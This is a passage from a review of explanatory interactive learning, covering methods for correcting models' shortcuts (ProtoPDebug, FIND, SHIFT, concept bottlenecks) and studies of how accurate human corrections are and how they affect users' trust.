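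A correction is now a mask over the table instead of the pixels. If a user states that grey should never matter, the program marks the grey column for every object in every picture. A rule can also cover a single picture or a single class. The training loss gains the term

*λ* Σ *r*(*A*ᵛ, *e*ʰ) + (1 − *λ*) Σ *r*(*A*ˢ, *e*ᵍ)

where *A*ᵛ and *A*ˢ are the masks for the pixels and the table, and *e*ʰ and *e*ᵍ are the corresponding explanations. The function *r* can be Ross and colleagues' penalty or the squared difference between mask and explanation. The number *λ* divides the weight between the two kinds of feedback.

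The researchers tested this on CLEVR-Hans, a set of computer-generated scenes of simple solid objects. In the version with three classes, scenes in the first class contain a large cube and a large cylinder, and the cube is always grey in the training and validation pictures. Scenes in the second class contain a small metal cube and a small sphere, and the sphere is always metal in those pictures. The third class has a large blue sphere and a small yellow one, with no confounder. In the test pictures, the large cube's colour and the small sphere's material vary.

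| Model | Test accuracy, three classes | Test accuracy, seven classes |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 70.3% | 84.5% |
| Convolutional network, with masks of the relevant objects | 70.8% | 89.3% |
| Table model | 81.7% | 91.0% |
| Table model, with corrections to the table | 91.3% | 95.0% |

Every model scored at least 96% on the validation pictures, which contained the confounders. On the three-class version, pixel masks moved the convolutional network's heat maps to the relevant objects but hardly changed its accuracy. This is because a mask of a grey cube also includes the cube's colour.

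Corrections to the table worked much better, but the comparison makes them look more effective than they were. More than half of the table model's advantage on the three classes came from its design and was there before any correction. Its first part had learned the attributes from labelled scenes, so somebody had already chosen the right concepts. The simulated user also supplied the complete rule for each class, which is much more than a person would say after noticing one mistake.

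A single rule, that grey never matters, is closer to what a real user might offer. It raised accuracy on the first class from 53% to 84%, but overall accuracy only from 81.7% to 83.3%. The three classes are equally large, so accuracy on the other two must have fallen from about 96% to 83% on average. The rule apparently did some harm as well as good, although results varied by several points between runs. The broader rule "never use colour" would be wrong here, because colour defines the third class.

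### Forbidding a prototype

Part-prototype networks do not need a list of concepts in advance, because they learn prototypes for each class during training. Each prototype matches a patch of a training picture, such as a bird's wing. To classify a new picture, the network measures how closely some patch of it resembles each prototype and adds up the weighted similarities. A confounder can affect the prediction only through a prototype, and a person can inspect the prototypes one by one.

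*Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2022) describes a loop called ProtoPDebug. For each prototype, the program shows the training pictures that match it best. If the user rejects a match, the program cuts out the matching patch and stores it as forbidden, either for all classes or only for one, since snow might be a valid reason for "winter" but not for "wolf". The user can also mark good patches to keep. The program then retrains the network with two extra loss terms. One penalises the strongest similarity between a class's prototypes and its forbidden patches, and the other rewards similarity to the patches marked to keep.

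One such correction can replace many masks, because a blue square is irrelevant wherever it appears. Bontempelli and colleagues added coloured squares to the training pictures of three of five bird species. With one forbidden patch per square, the network performed as well as one trained on clean pictures. An older method that uses pixel masks did not, even with a mask for every training picture.

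Natural confounders took several rounds to correct. The researchers chose five species for which backgrounds misled the network most. After the user forbade some tree branches, the network relied on a chain instead, so the user had to forbid that too. Average F1 eventually rose from 0.56 to 0.62. On chest X-rays from collections not used in training, the loop raised F1 for detecting COVID-19 from 0.26 to 0.54. The corrected network was still weak, since labelling every X-ray as positive would give an F1 of 0.51.

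Retraining after each round is slow and does not guarantee that a forbidden prototype stays away. Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, instead keep the prototypes fixed and calculate which sets of weights on them work almost as well as the best set, *w*\*. They approximate the training loss by

*ℓ*(*w*) ≈ *ℓ*(*w*\*) + ½(*w* − *w*\*)ᵀ*H*(*w* − *w*\*)

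where *H* describes how steeply the loss rises around *w*\*. The weights that keep the loss under a chosen limit form an ellipsoid. Removing a prototype means setting its weight to zero, so the program looks for a point in the ellipsoid where that weight is zero. This takes seconds, and if no such point exists, the program warns the user.

Suppose the best loss is 0.50, the limit is 0.55, and a prototype has a weight of 3 and a curvature of 0.01. Ignoring the other prototypes, removing it adds ½ × 0.01 × 3² = 0.045 to the loss, which stays within the limit. With a weight of 4, removing it would add 0.08 and exceed the limit, so the program would reject the removal.

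Donnelly and colleagues asked online workers to remove prototypes that focused on coloured squares from a network with 1,509 prototypes, 27 of which clearly did so. The researchers rejected 20 of the 51 people who finished because they had found at most two of the 27 or had removed more than two prototypes taken from pictures without squares. The other 31 removed an average of 81 prototypes each in about 34 minutes. Deleting these prototypes lowered accuracy by 6.4 percentage points, but adjusting the remaining weights afterwards reduced the loss to 0.5 points. The validation pictures had no squares, so removing a harmful shortcut might have been expected to improve accuracy on them. Pictures with misleading squares would have given a clearer test.

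The warning can also mislead, because it is based on the training loss, which a confounder lowers too. In a network for skin lesions, the researchers removed nine of 21 prototypes, and accuracy rose from 70.4% to 71.0%. The program warned against removing a tenth that also looked confounded, and removing it anyway lowered accuracy to 57.9%. But the network only needed a replacement for that prototype. After the researchers added 25 randomly chosen prototypes and discarded the bad ones, they could remove all ten suspects, and accuracy returned to 70.4%.

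### Overwriting a concept for one prediction

Concept bottleneck models also make predictions from named concepts. One might estimate whether a knee X-ray shows bone spurs, then use this and other estimates to grade the patient's arthritis. A user who sees a wrong estimate can overwrite it, and the model recalculates the grade. In an example from *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), a user corrects a wrong prediction by setting the value for "a sign that says barbershop" to zero.

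This kind of correction fixes one prediction but doesn't change the model, so the same mistake can return with the next picture. *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (2023) adds a memory of past corrections that the model can reuse. It also distinguishes between estimating a concept wrongly and drawing the wrong conclusion from a correct estimate. Overwriting a concept helps with the first kind of error, but a shortcut is usually the second kind. The model in CLEVR-Hans correctly identified the cube as grey, so a user could have changed its prediction only by entering a false colour.

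Overwriting a concept estimate has limits even when the estimate is wrong. In most of these models, correcting one concept does not update related ones. *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) addresses this by modelling how concepts depend on each other. Estimates can also carry information about the label beyond the concept they are named after, which researchers call leakage. Replacing such an estimate with the true value discards that information and may make the prediction worse.

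*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that a penalty on surplus information made accuracy rise steadily as more groups of concepts were corrected. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) found that two models with similar accuracy before correction could benefit from it by different amounts. In both papers, the corrections came from the dataset's true values.

### Switching off a text classifier's features

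Most networks have internal features, numbers that the last layer combines into a prediction, but no named concepts or prototypes. *FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020) let people switch features off. Its text classifiers had 30 features, each of which responded to certain sequences of two to four words. For each feature, people saw a word cloud of the sequences in the training texts that activated it most.

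Ten online workers looked at each cloud and chose the class it suggested, or said that it could be either. If the majority disagreed with the way the network used the feature, the program disabled it:

*p* = softmax((*W* ⊙ *Q*)*f* + *b*)

Here *f* holds the features, *W* and *b* are the last layer's weights and offsets, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. *Q* starts as a grid of ones and is multiplied with *W* entry by entry. Disabling a feature sets its column in *Q* to zero. The program then retrains only the last layer, so the change applies to every future text.

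The researchers tried this on the newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity, where the classifier had learned to treat names such as Keith and Schneider as signs of atheism. Based on the workers' votes, they disabled about 14 of the 30 features. F1 fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on newsgroup posts but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on web pages about religion, where the names were no use.

A second test used short biographies of surgeons and nurses, in which gender was the confounder. Disabling about 11 features reduced the gap between women and men in false positives from 0.250 to 0.163, and in false negatives from 0.338 to 0.149. On a dataset of abusive messages, however, the workers' votes increased gender bias. Many features there responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women. A feature could only be kept or disabled as a whole, and the workers kept these because they were relevant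 to abuse. One annotator then disabled every feature involving gendered words, 18 of the 30. This reduced most of the bias measures but lowered F1 on the original dataset by about 4%.

### Removing features from a language model

Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate such mixtures. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity **x** as a sum of many possible directions, only a few of which are active at once:

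**x** = Σ *f*ᵢ**v**ᵢ + **b** + **ε**

Each direction **v**ᵢ is a feature and *f*ᵢ is its strength. The vector **b** is a constant, and **ε** is whatever the features don't capture. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used these features in a correction method called SHIFT.

The researchers built a classifier on Pythia-70M, a small language model, and trained it to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender alone predicted every label. The researchers then estimated how much the classifier's success depended on each feature by approximating the effect of setting it to zero. This left 67 features to inspect. For each one, they looked at texts that activated it and at the words whose probability changed most without it. They judged 55 to be irrelevant to profession and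 set them to zero.

The table shows accuracy on biographies with equal numbers of men and women in each profession. The gender column gives the share of predictions that match the person's gender instead of the profession, so 50% is ideal. The worst group is the combination of gender and profession, out of four, on which the classifier is least accurate.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
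|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features removed, then retrained on the same biased data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

This is unusually strong evidence that a correction can remove a shortcut. Gender did not predict profession in the test data, and the shortcut did not return even after retraining on data in which gender predicted every label. Choosing features by human judgement also worked as well as automatically choosing 55 features using balanced data, and it worked better on the worst group.

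Marks and colleagues present SHIFT as a method for finding unknown shortcuts, but their experiment is weaker evidence for that use because they had set up the confounder themselves and knew to look for gender. The method also needs sparse autoencoders, which are expensive to train, and theirs missed 1% to 15% of the variation in the model's activity. A shortcut in the missed part would have no readable feature to remove.

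### Can people tell what a feature means?

Marks and colleagues also tried SHIFT with neurons, the model's own units, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. Online workers rated sparse features much easier to interpret than neurons. If people could interpret neurons, they could correct a model without training an autoencoder.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) made this more plausible in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They found that neurons in a language model's MLP layers, which process each token separately, describe the model's computations as sparsely as autoencoder features do. Marks and colleagues used "neuron" more broadly, for any single coordinate of the model's internal activity, which may explain part of the difference in results.

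In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neuron poles (a neuron's positive or negative side) in one model have one main job. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata calls the audits behind these estimates preliminary and warns that the numbers depend on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as one job.

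In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, 2026), Shone and Dunlap studied both what activates a model's neurons and what those neurons add to its output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. But a neuron can serve unrelated purposes at different times. One neuron adds the name "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper. An automatic description of what activates this neuron does not mention "John".

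Someone who switched off the "John" neuron as a religious confounder would also affect answers about the password tool. FIND asks people which class a feature suggests, but its word clouds show only what activates the feature. SHIFT's display also shows which words the feature makes more or less likely, so people have a better chance of noticing what removing it would change.

Working with a readable unit does not guarantee that a concept is completely removed, either. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap examined methods that train models to forget hazardous knowledge and found that most appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Examining neurons helped show how it was hidden, which suggests that reading them could also be a way to check a correction.

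The number of neurons remains a practical obstacle. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) kept only the strongest 8% or so of the neurons they tested for each token, and their model's loss rose by just 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit to 23 models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues already considered 768 features a lot of work for people to review. A person correcting a large model would need a program to narrow the choice first, as SHIFT did, and could then judge only the features the program selected.

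## How accurate are people's corrections?

Narrowing the choice of features, as SHIFT did, only helps if people judge the remaining ones correctly. Their corrections can go wrong in three ways:

- Misplacement: the person knows what matters but marks the wrong part of the input.
- Misjudgement: the person marks what they meant to mark but is mistaken about whether it is relevant.
- Harmful local edits: the correction makes sense for the example or score in front of the person but makes the model worse on new data.

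Simulated users normally make none of these errors. Experiments with deliberately bad masks show how such errors affect a network, but not how often people make them.

### Putting the mark in the right place

In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025) measured how accurately people placed corrections, using two experiments with 713 people recruited online. The participants believed they were correcting a classifier that detected faces. Each picture contained one heavily blurred face, and a box showed the region that had supposedly led to the classifier's decision. Participants had six seconds to confirm the box or drag it onto the face, but could not resize it.

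In the first experiment, 359 people judged 40 pictures each. The box matched the face in 24 pictures, covered a quarter of it in eight and missed it completely in the other eight. Accuracy, measured as the share of the face that the box covered after the participant's response, averaged about 0.76.

Judging how much the corrections achieved requires comparing this figure with what a person would have scored by confirming every box without correcting anything. That score can be calculated from the experiment's design.

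| Pictures | Accuracy if the person confirms every box | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| Easy | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| Difficult | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Box already correct | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Box wrong | 0.13 | 0.69 |

Participants greatly improved the wrong boxes, but they also moved many boxes that were already correct. On the difficult pictures, the damage to correct boxes slightly outweighed the repairs. The researchers chose these pictures because people in pilot studies did badly on them. The balance would also be better for a model whose explanations were usually wrong. Still, a program that asks for corrections should probably let people say that they cannot tell.

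The average also doesn't show what kind of mistakes people made. A score of 0.76 could mean every box was off by about an eighth of its width and height, or three quarters of the boxes were perfect and the rest missed the face. The difference matters because a slightly shifted mask still covers most of a confounder, while one that misses it may penalise the network for using valid evidence.

Pesenti and colleagues mainly studied whether the order of the model's mistakes affects people's corrections. The share of correct boxes rose from 40% in the first half of the session to 80% in the second for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed at 60% for a third. Accuracy was almost identical in the three groups, at 0.75 or 0.76. The clearest effect was on difficult pictures where the model's box was wrong. After correction, the boxes of people who had seen many errors early overlapped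 the model's by 19% on average, compared with 24% in the other two groups. Early errors seem to have made people slightly less inclined to follow the model.

The second experiment had 354 participants and two sessions. Between the sessions, participants waited five seconds while the program supposedly updated the model using everyone's feedback. In the first session, 40%, 60% or 80% of the boxes were correct, depending on the group, but the second session was the same for everyone. Average accuracy in the second session was 0.78 in all three groups, and experience in the first session did not affect how closely people followed the model.

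These results are reassuring about order but are weaker evidence about corrections in general. The classifier was fictitious and nobody retrained a model, so the experiments cannot show whether corrections of this quality would have been good enough. Finding a face also takes no expertise, and participants knew from the instructions that the face was the right reason. The ear specialists who used MEDebiaser, by contrast, had to work out the right region themselves.

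In *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance*, Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021) found that early impressions of a tool affected how people used and judged it. They gave students a tool that searched 30 cooking videos for actions such as cutting a carrot, and asked them to check whether the kitchen staff were following a list of rules. Some rules involved things the tool detected well, and others things it detected badly. Among the 110 students in the analysis, those who began with the tool's strengths answered more questions about the rules incorrectly than those who began with its weaknesses. The students who began with its weaknesses, however, underestimated what the tool could do.

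Explanations did not remove this effect. They made students more confident that they could predict the tool's output, but students with and without explanations both predicted it correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Pesenti and colleagues point out that Nourani and colleagues' participants chose what to inspect and could not correct the tool, unlike users in XIL. The effort of checking may also explain the different results. Checking a search result means watching the video, which takes longer than looking at a picture to check a box, so a good first impression gives people a reason to skip it. If so, early impressions would matter more for corrections to long documents or medical scans than to pictures of faces.

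### Judging what is relevant

Even a perfectly placed mark harms the model if the person is wrong about what matters. *End-User Feature Labeling* (Das, Moore and colleagues, 2013) tested how well 43 people with no background in machine learning could judge which text was relevant. Each person read 24 newsgroup messages about computers, things for sale, medicine and space. They had 12 minutes to highlight any text that would help a program recognise the topic of future messages, and highlighted about eight features per topic.

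The researchers compared these choices with "ideal" ones, the words with the highest information gain across the whole collection. The participants' choices had an average information gain of 0.035, less than half the 0.078 of the ideal words. Classifiers trained with the participants' choices had F1 scores up to about 10% lower than classifiers trained with the ideal words, but the participants' choices still significantly improved every supervised method the researchers tested.

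Some of the shortfall may not be error. The ideal word for medicine was "writes", which no participant chose. The word is as unrelated to medicine as "Posting" is to atheism, and presumably comes from the line that introduces a quoted message. Information gain is high for any word that goes with the label in this collection, including confounders. The test messages came from the same newsgroups, so using confounders also raises the F1 scores. The participants' words were closer in meaning to the topics than the ideal ones were, according to a database of common-sense associations. A person who leaves out "writes" is correcting the model as intended, but scores lower in this comparison.

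The program could not have selected about 40% of the features participants chose, such as the phrase "space shuttle" or the combination of "for sale" and a dollar sign. On average, phrases were slightly more informative than the single words people chose, while combinations of separate words, such as "cold" with "flu", were much less informative.

People can also reject valid evidence. *Why is “Problems” Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* (Qu, Arguello and Wang, 2024) examines words that help a classifier recognise positive or negative product reviews but look wrong to a reader. In reviews of car products, "fit" is a sign of a negative review, because customers rarely mention that a part fits but complain when it doesn't. "Problems" is a sign of a positive review, because satisfied customers write "no more problems". The words were valid evidence, since each classifier had learned from 200,000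 reviews and did well on new ones, and removing any of the words used in the test significantly lowered its performance.

The researchers showed 300 people four such words each and asked which sentiment each word indicated and whether the program should treat it as strong evidence. Without help, people chose the right sentiment half the time and got both answers right only a quarter of the time, the same as guessing. In a correction loop, many of them would have told the program to ignore a useful word or to treat it as evidence of the wrong sentiment. The researchers deliberately chose puzzling words, so these figures do not measure how well people judge ordinary ones.

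People made better judgements when they saw a chart of how many positive and negative reviews contained the word, but they found it no more understandable, helpful or trustworthy than having no tool. They judged well and also gave the tools higher ratings when the program combined the chart with example reviews or with common phrases containing the word.

Such a chart is less useful when the word might be a confounder. A chart of the pneumonia records, for example, might have persuaded a doctor to accept the asthma rule. "Fit" and asthma are both surprising predictors of the label in the data. Whether to keep them depends on why they predict it and whether that reason will still hold where people use the model. Example reviews can show why "fit" is a bad sign, but patient records would help explain the asthma rule only if they showed what treatment each patient had received.

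### When the explanation influences the answer

Seeing an explanation may also change how a person judges the prediction. In *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)* (2020), 36 online workers judged from census details whether people earned more than $80,000 a year. A third of the workers only supplied labels, a third also saw the model's prediction, and a third saw the prediction with a bar chart of the five features that influenced it most.

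Adding the chart to the prediction helped workers who knew the task well to label more accurately, but made those who knew it less well less accurate. The less knowledgeable workers became more likely to agree with wrong predictions, perhaps because they took the explanation as an argument for the prediction instead of a way to find fault with it. This evidence is tentative because each group had only 12 people, and the trained models did not differ significantly between groups. The task was also hard, because the program selected the cases where its predictions were least certain. Even one of the researchers, who knew the data well, matched the census records only 75% of the time.

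The workers who saw the chart could also comment on it, and they often asked for changes that most correction methods don't support. In 81 comments, the largest group, they wanted to adjust how much a feature counted, such as giving marital status somewhat less weight. Only 28 comments were requests to remove or add a feature or reverse its direction, and ten were about combinations, such as education mattering less above a certain age. An annotation mask cannot express most of these requests, because a person who thinks a feature counts for too much can only mark it as irrelevant or leave it alone, and neither matches their opinion. EluciDebug's bars would be better suited to requests like these.

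The workers rated explanations higher when the model's prediction was correct than when it was wrong. But among predictions they agreed with, their ratings did not distinguish correct predictions from wrong ones. The study suggests that people may be less inclined to accept a prediction and reject its explanation than to reject a prediction and accept its explanation. If so, they will seldom volunteer a correction when a prediction is right for the wrong reasons, which is when XIL most needs one.

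### Sensible edits that do not improve the model

People can judge each feature reasonably and still fail to improve the model. In *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, Wu, Weld and Heer (2019) asked 25 students and researchers with machine learning experience to improve a classifier of film reviews. Each participant started with a classifier trained on 400 reviews, with about 6,460 words and phrases as features. The program showed the participant the 56 most informative features one at a time. Each came with ten short excerpts and the classifier's F1 scores with and without that feature on a development set of 100 other reviews. The participant then kept or removed the feature, and the program retrained the classifier.

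On average, participants removed 28 words. F1 rose from 0.767 to 0.807 on the development set but fell from 0.774 to 0.763 on 2,500 reviews that nobody had used in deciding which words to remove. The drop was not statistically significant, so the experiment does not establish that the edits did harm, but the improvement on the development set did not carry over to new reviews.

A person can raise a classifier's score on development reviews by removing useful words. In a simplified example, a classifier gets 77 of 100 development reviews right, and a person tries removing 20 words, each of which is slightly useful. Each removal changes the result for one development review, with a 45% chance of correcting an error and a 55% chance of creating one. If the person keeps only the removals that raise the score, they will remove nine words on average, and the development score will rise to 86.

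Each removal lowers accuracy on new reviews by an average of 0.1 percentage points, which is the difference between the two chances divided by 100, because the removal affects only one review in 100. Removing nine words therefore lowers accuracy from 77% to 76.1%. The score on the screen supported every decision, but it mostly measured luck. The person has overfitted the model by adapting it to chance patterns in the data they were using.

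Only about half of the words the participants removed had a score indicating that they should be removed. In a statistical model of their decisions, a word's emotional strength had about three times as much influence as the change in F1, and 100 online workers in a related experiment weighed the two similarly. People therefore tended to keep words such as "awful" and remove neutral ones. Neutral words can still be useful to a classifier, as Qu and colleagues found with product reviews.

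To test more conditions than they could with real participants, Wu and colleagues ran 97,200 simulations of users who followed the score, their intuition or a mixture. None of these strategies reliably improved the classifiers. Edits helped slightly when the program had 500 labelled examples and hurt slightly when it had 5,000, which agrees with EluciDebug's results.

The study gives reason for caution about edits guided by a score, but it is weaker evidence against correcting shortcuts. Participants had no confounder to find, and removing one would not have improved results on test reviews from the same source as the training reviews. They also saw no explanations of individual predictions, and could only keep a word or remove it completely.

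### Modelling what the user has already seen

People who see a model's explanation before correcting the model may just repeat what it has learned from its training data. If the program treats their answer as independent evidence, it counts the same data twice. In *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction*, Daee, Peltola and colleagues (2017) propose working out what the person has added.

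Their program predicts star ratings from the words in reviews of kitchen products. For each word, it shows the probability *m* that the word is relevant, estimated from the training data, and the user moves a slider to their own estimate *u*. The researchers assume that the user has combined the displayed estimate with their own knowledge by Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability. The strength of the user's own evidence is then

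[*u*/(1 − *u*)] / [*m*/(1 − *m*)]

A value of 1 means that the user has added nothing, and larger values mean stronger evidence that the word is relevant.

For "best", the program showed 0.89, and users answered 0.90 on average. The formula gives 9.0/8.1, or about 1.1, so users had mostly confirmed what they saw. If the program treated their answer as independent evidence, it would multiply the odds of 8.1 by 9.0 and calculate a 99% probability that the word was relevant. For "recommend", the program showed only 0.16, but users answered 0.74. The formula gives about 15, so users provided strong evidence of the word's relevance, which the training data had not supplied.

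The analysis included 45 of the 48 students and researchers who took part. The table shows the average squared error of the predicted ratings, so lower is better.

| What users saw | No feedback | Feedback taken at face value | Feedback adjusted for what users saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliders at zero (23 people) | 1.835 | 1.749 | – |
| Sliders at the program's estimate (22 people) | 1.835 | 1.744 | 1.705 |

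The adjustment increased the benefit of the feedback by about 40% and improved the predictions for all 22 people. Hiding the program's estimates did not help, since the group that could not see them did no better than the other group did before the adjustment.

The method assumes that people reason more carefully than they do. Ten of the 22 participants said that they had not paid much attention to the estimates, and nobody updates probabilities exactly by Bayes' theorem. The experiment also had only one round of feedback on a simple linear model, whereas in an XIL loop the program would have to track what a person had learned from many explanations. The adjustment prevents the program from counting its own estimates twice, but it does not correct false beliefs that the person already held. For example, if a user is wrongly sure that "problems" cannot indicate a positive review, the formula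 will treat this as strong knowledge.

### Down-weighting, undoing and checking corrections

A program can also treat a correction as a suggestion instead of an order. Wu and colleagues recommend this but did not test it. Das and colleagues provide some indirect support, because the methods they compared differed in how well they worked with participants' imperfect choices of words. Settles' method, which adds imaginary occurrences of the chosen words, did best with these choices. A support vector machine that rescaled the chosen words and added artificial documents gained the least from the participants' choices.

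However, down-weighting users' corrections breaks EluciDebug's principle of always honouring their feedback. Reducing the weight of every correction equally also weakens good corrections as much as bad ones. It would be better to down-weight only doubtful corrections, such as those that contradict the same person's earlier answers. The program could also wait until a correction recurs, but in Dasgupta and Sabato's rule learner this delay led to many more mistakes.

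An undo button helps only if people notice that something has gone wrong. It would not have helped Wu and colleagues' participants much, because they mostly saw their development scores improve. The researchers suggest that a program could automatically restore an earlier version when edits conflict, but it would need a better measure than the development score, which misled the participants.

Developers can measure whether corrections help by testing the model on data that played no part in them, as long as nobody uses the results to choose the next edit. Otherwise, the test data becomes another development set. Wu and colleagues mention a technique from research on data privacy that allows developers to reuse a test set more safely. But if the held-out data has the same confounder as the training data, a good correction can look bad. Rejecting every correction that lowered held-out accuracy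 would have restored the agar shortcut in Schramowski and colleagues' sugar beet network.

### Asking several people

Combining several people's answers works well when their mistakes are independent. If each of five people has a 70% chance of being right about a region, the majority will be right 84% of the time. Random errors in placement should partly cancel out in the same way.

Voting makes shared mistakes worse. In Qu and colleagues' test, each person had only a 25% chance of judging a puzzling word correctly without help. If five such people voted, the majority would be right about 10% of the time. FIND had a similar problem when workers voted to keep features that mixed abuse with words about women.

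Everyone who votes also has to judge the same words. Only ten of Das and colleagues' 43 participants chose "sale", the most informative word for the messages about things for sale, although others may have included it in a phrase. A majority rule would have discarded it. The participants also agreed less about computers and medicine, where their choices were spread over many technical terms, than about space and things for sale. People who highlight freely stop when they have marked enough, so they may leave out words they consider relevant. It is therefore safer to collect everyone's highlights first and then ask several people about each one.

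A language model could help decide which of those questions need more care. Qu and colleagues had people judge by intuition whether each of 600 words sounded positive or negative, and a language model's estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with their answers. A program could use such estimates to find words whose role in the classifier is likely to surprise people, and show examples before accepting a correction. But this similarity to people's intuitions is also a reason not to let the language model make corrections from the words alone, since it would probably reject "problems" for the same reason people do.

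## How does giving corrections affect users' trust?

Correcting a model may change how much a person trusts it, as well as how well it works. Teso and Kersting hoped for this effect on trust when they proposed XIL. They drew on research that links trust in a machine to seeing that it is competent, understanding it, and being able to direct it. Active learning offers little of this, but people who watch a model's reasons change and can correct them should come to trust or distrust the model as it deserves.

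Most studies of this idea ask people to rate their trust. A few also record behaviour, such as how often people accept the model's predictions. Neither measure shows whether the trust is warranted, which depends on how well the model works and whether its reasons will still hold where people use it.

### Watching explanations change

Teso and Kersting gave a questionnaire to 17 students taking a deep learning course. The task was to classify black-and-white images of three by three pixels, and the students knew the right rule: an image is positive if both top corners are white. They followed three training sessions with the same five images, predictions and labels. The model got the first three images wrong and the last two right. The first session had no explanations. In the other two, the program highlighted the two pixels that mattered most to each prediction. The highlights settled on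 the top corners in the second session but not in the third.

| Students who answered yes | No explanations | Explanations reached the right rule | Explanations did not reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the model learned to classify images correctly? | 65% | 76% | 29% |
| Has it learned the right rule? | 35% | 65% | 12% |
| Would you like to check it on ten more images? | 82% | 71% | 41% |

The predictions were identical, so the explanations probably caused the differences. Teso and Kersting interpret few students wanting further checks in the third session as a sign of confident distrust. But with 17 students, 35% is six people and 12% is two. The students also saw all three sessions, so their answers about one session could depend on the others.

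Schramowski and colleagues redesigned the study and ran it online with 106 people, each of whom saw only one version. Participants viewed 30 images while the simulated model's accuracy rose in three stages from 50% to 100%. One group saw no explanations. Another saw explanations that consistently showed the right rule from the sixth image onward. The third group saw explanations that consistently showed a wrong rule from the twelfth image onward, so by the end the model was right for the wrong reasons.

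The group with wrong explanations gave significantly lower ratings than the other two on a standard questionnaire about trust in automation. The groups with correct explanations and with none did not differ significantly. Trust that the model had learned the right rule rose with the model's accuracy in those two groups, but did not change significantly in the group with wrong explanations, even when every prediction was correct. The larger study therefore supports only part of the original hope, since correct explanations did not clearly increase trust.

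Participants in both studies could recognise a bad explanation because the researchers had told them the right rule. Adebayo and colleagues' participants, who had to find an unknown confounder, were much less likely to reject a faulty model. Participants in the first two studies also had no way to check whether the model really used the highlighted pixels. They would presumably have trusted a model just as much if it had highlighted the right pixels while using others.

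In both studies, participants watched someone else supply the labels and made no corrections themselves. The results therefore concern the effect of seeing a model's reasons, not of being able to change them.

In *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, workers taught models by judging incomes, and only their labels changed the models. Each worker taught an early model with about 65% accuracy and a late one with about 80%, in random order. Workers who saw explanations rated their trust in the early model at 2.4 out of 5 on average, and in the late one at 3.0. They trusted the early model less than workers who only supplied labels did, and their trust rose significantly more between the two models. Among workers who only supplied labels, those with no experience of AI had especially high trust in the models. The study is the most direct evidence that explanations can bring users' trust closer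 to the level a model's accuracy warrants, though the groups were small.

The workers' trust ratings did not match how often they accepted the model's individual predictions. Those who saw explanations trusted the early model least, yet they agreed with 63% of its predictions, compared with 58% among workers who saw only predictions. The difference is small, but it fits with how less knowledgeable workers tended to accept wrong predictions when they saw explanations.

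### When correcting lowers trust

*Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020) tested the effect of making corrections. In the study, 153 online workers reviewed three rounds of 30 photographs in which a program had supposedly marked every face with a box. Everyone judged whether the program was right, and about half also had to correct its mistakes by deleting boxes or drawing new ones. The researchers told this half that the program would learn from their corrections, and made them wait 45 seconds between rounds while it supposedly did so.

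The researchers had prepared all the program's outputs by hand, so it never learned anything. Its accuracy rose from 70% to 90%, stayed at 80%, or fell from 90% to 70%, depending on the group. Everyone saw 18 errors in total.

People who made corrections trusted the program less and thought it less accurate than people who only judged the photographs. Both effects were modest, and neither depended on whether accuracy rose or fell. Participants noticed the changes in accuracy. Among those who made corrections, people who saw accuracy rise were more convinced that the program had used their input correctly than people who saw no change. But seeing an improvement did not significantly raise trust.

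Honeycutt and colleagues had expected corrections to raise trust when the program improved. They suggest that correcting lowered trust by making errors more memorable, because a person can confirm a right answer quickly but has to work on a wrong one. People may also have found the extra work annoying. The two groups saw the same outputs, so a worse program cannot explain the lower trust.

The study's design limits what this result shows about XIL in two ways. Only the group that made corrections expected the program to learn, so disappointment could have contributed to the result. Participants also corrected the boxes the program drew around faces, which are part of its predictions rather than its reasons for them.

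### Explanations without a way to respond

Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *No Explainability without Accountability*, varied explanations and feedback separately. They ran two experiments with 180 people each, using a naive Bayes classifier and the same hockey and baseball newsgroups as the EluciDebug study. Participants imagined sorting their boss's email and reviewed the classifier's predictions for 20 messages. Half saw the three most influential words highlighted. Some participants gave no feedback, some gave the correct label, and others gave the three words they considered most useful. The researchers said they would apply the feedback after the last message, so nobody expected the classifier to improve during the task.

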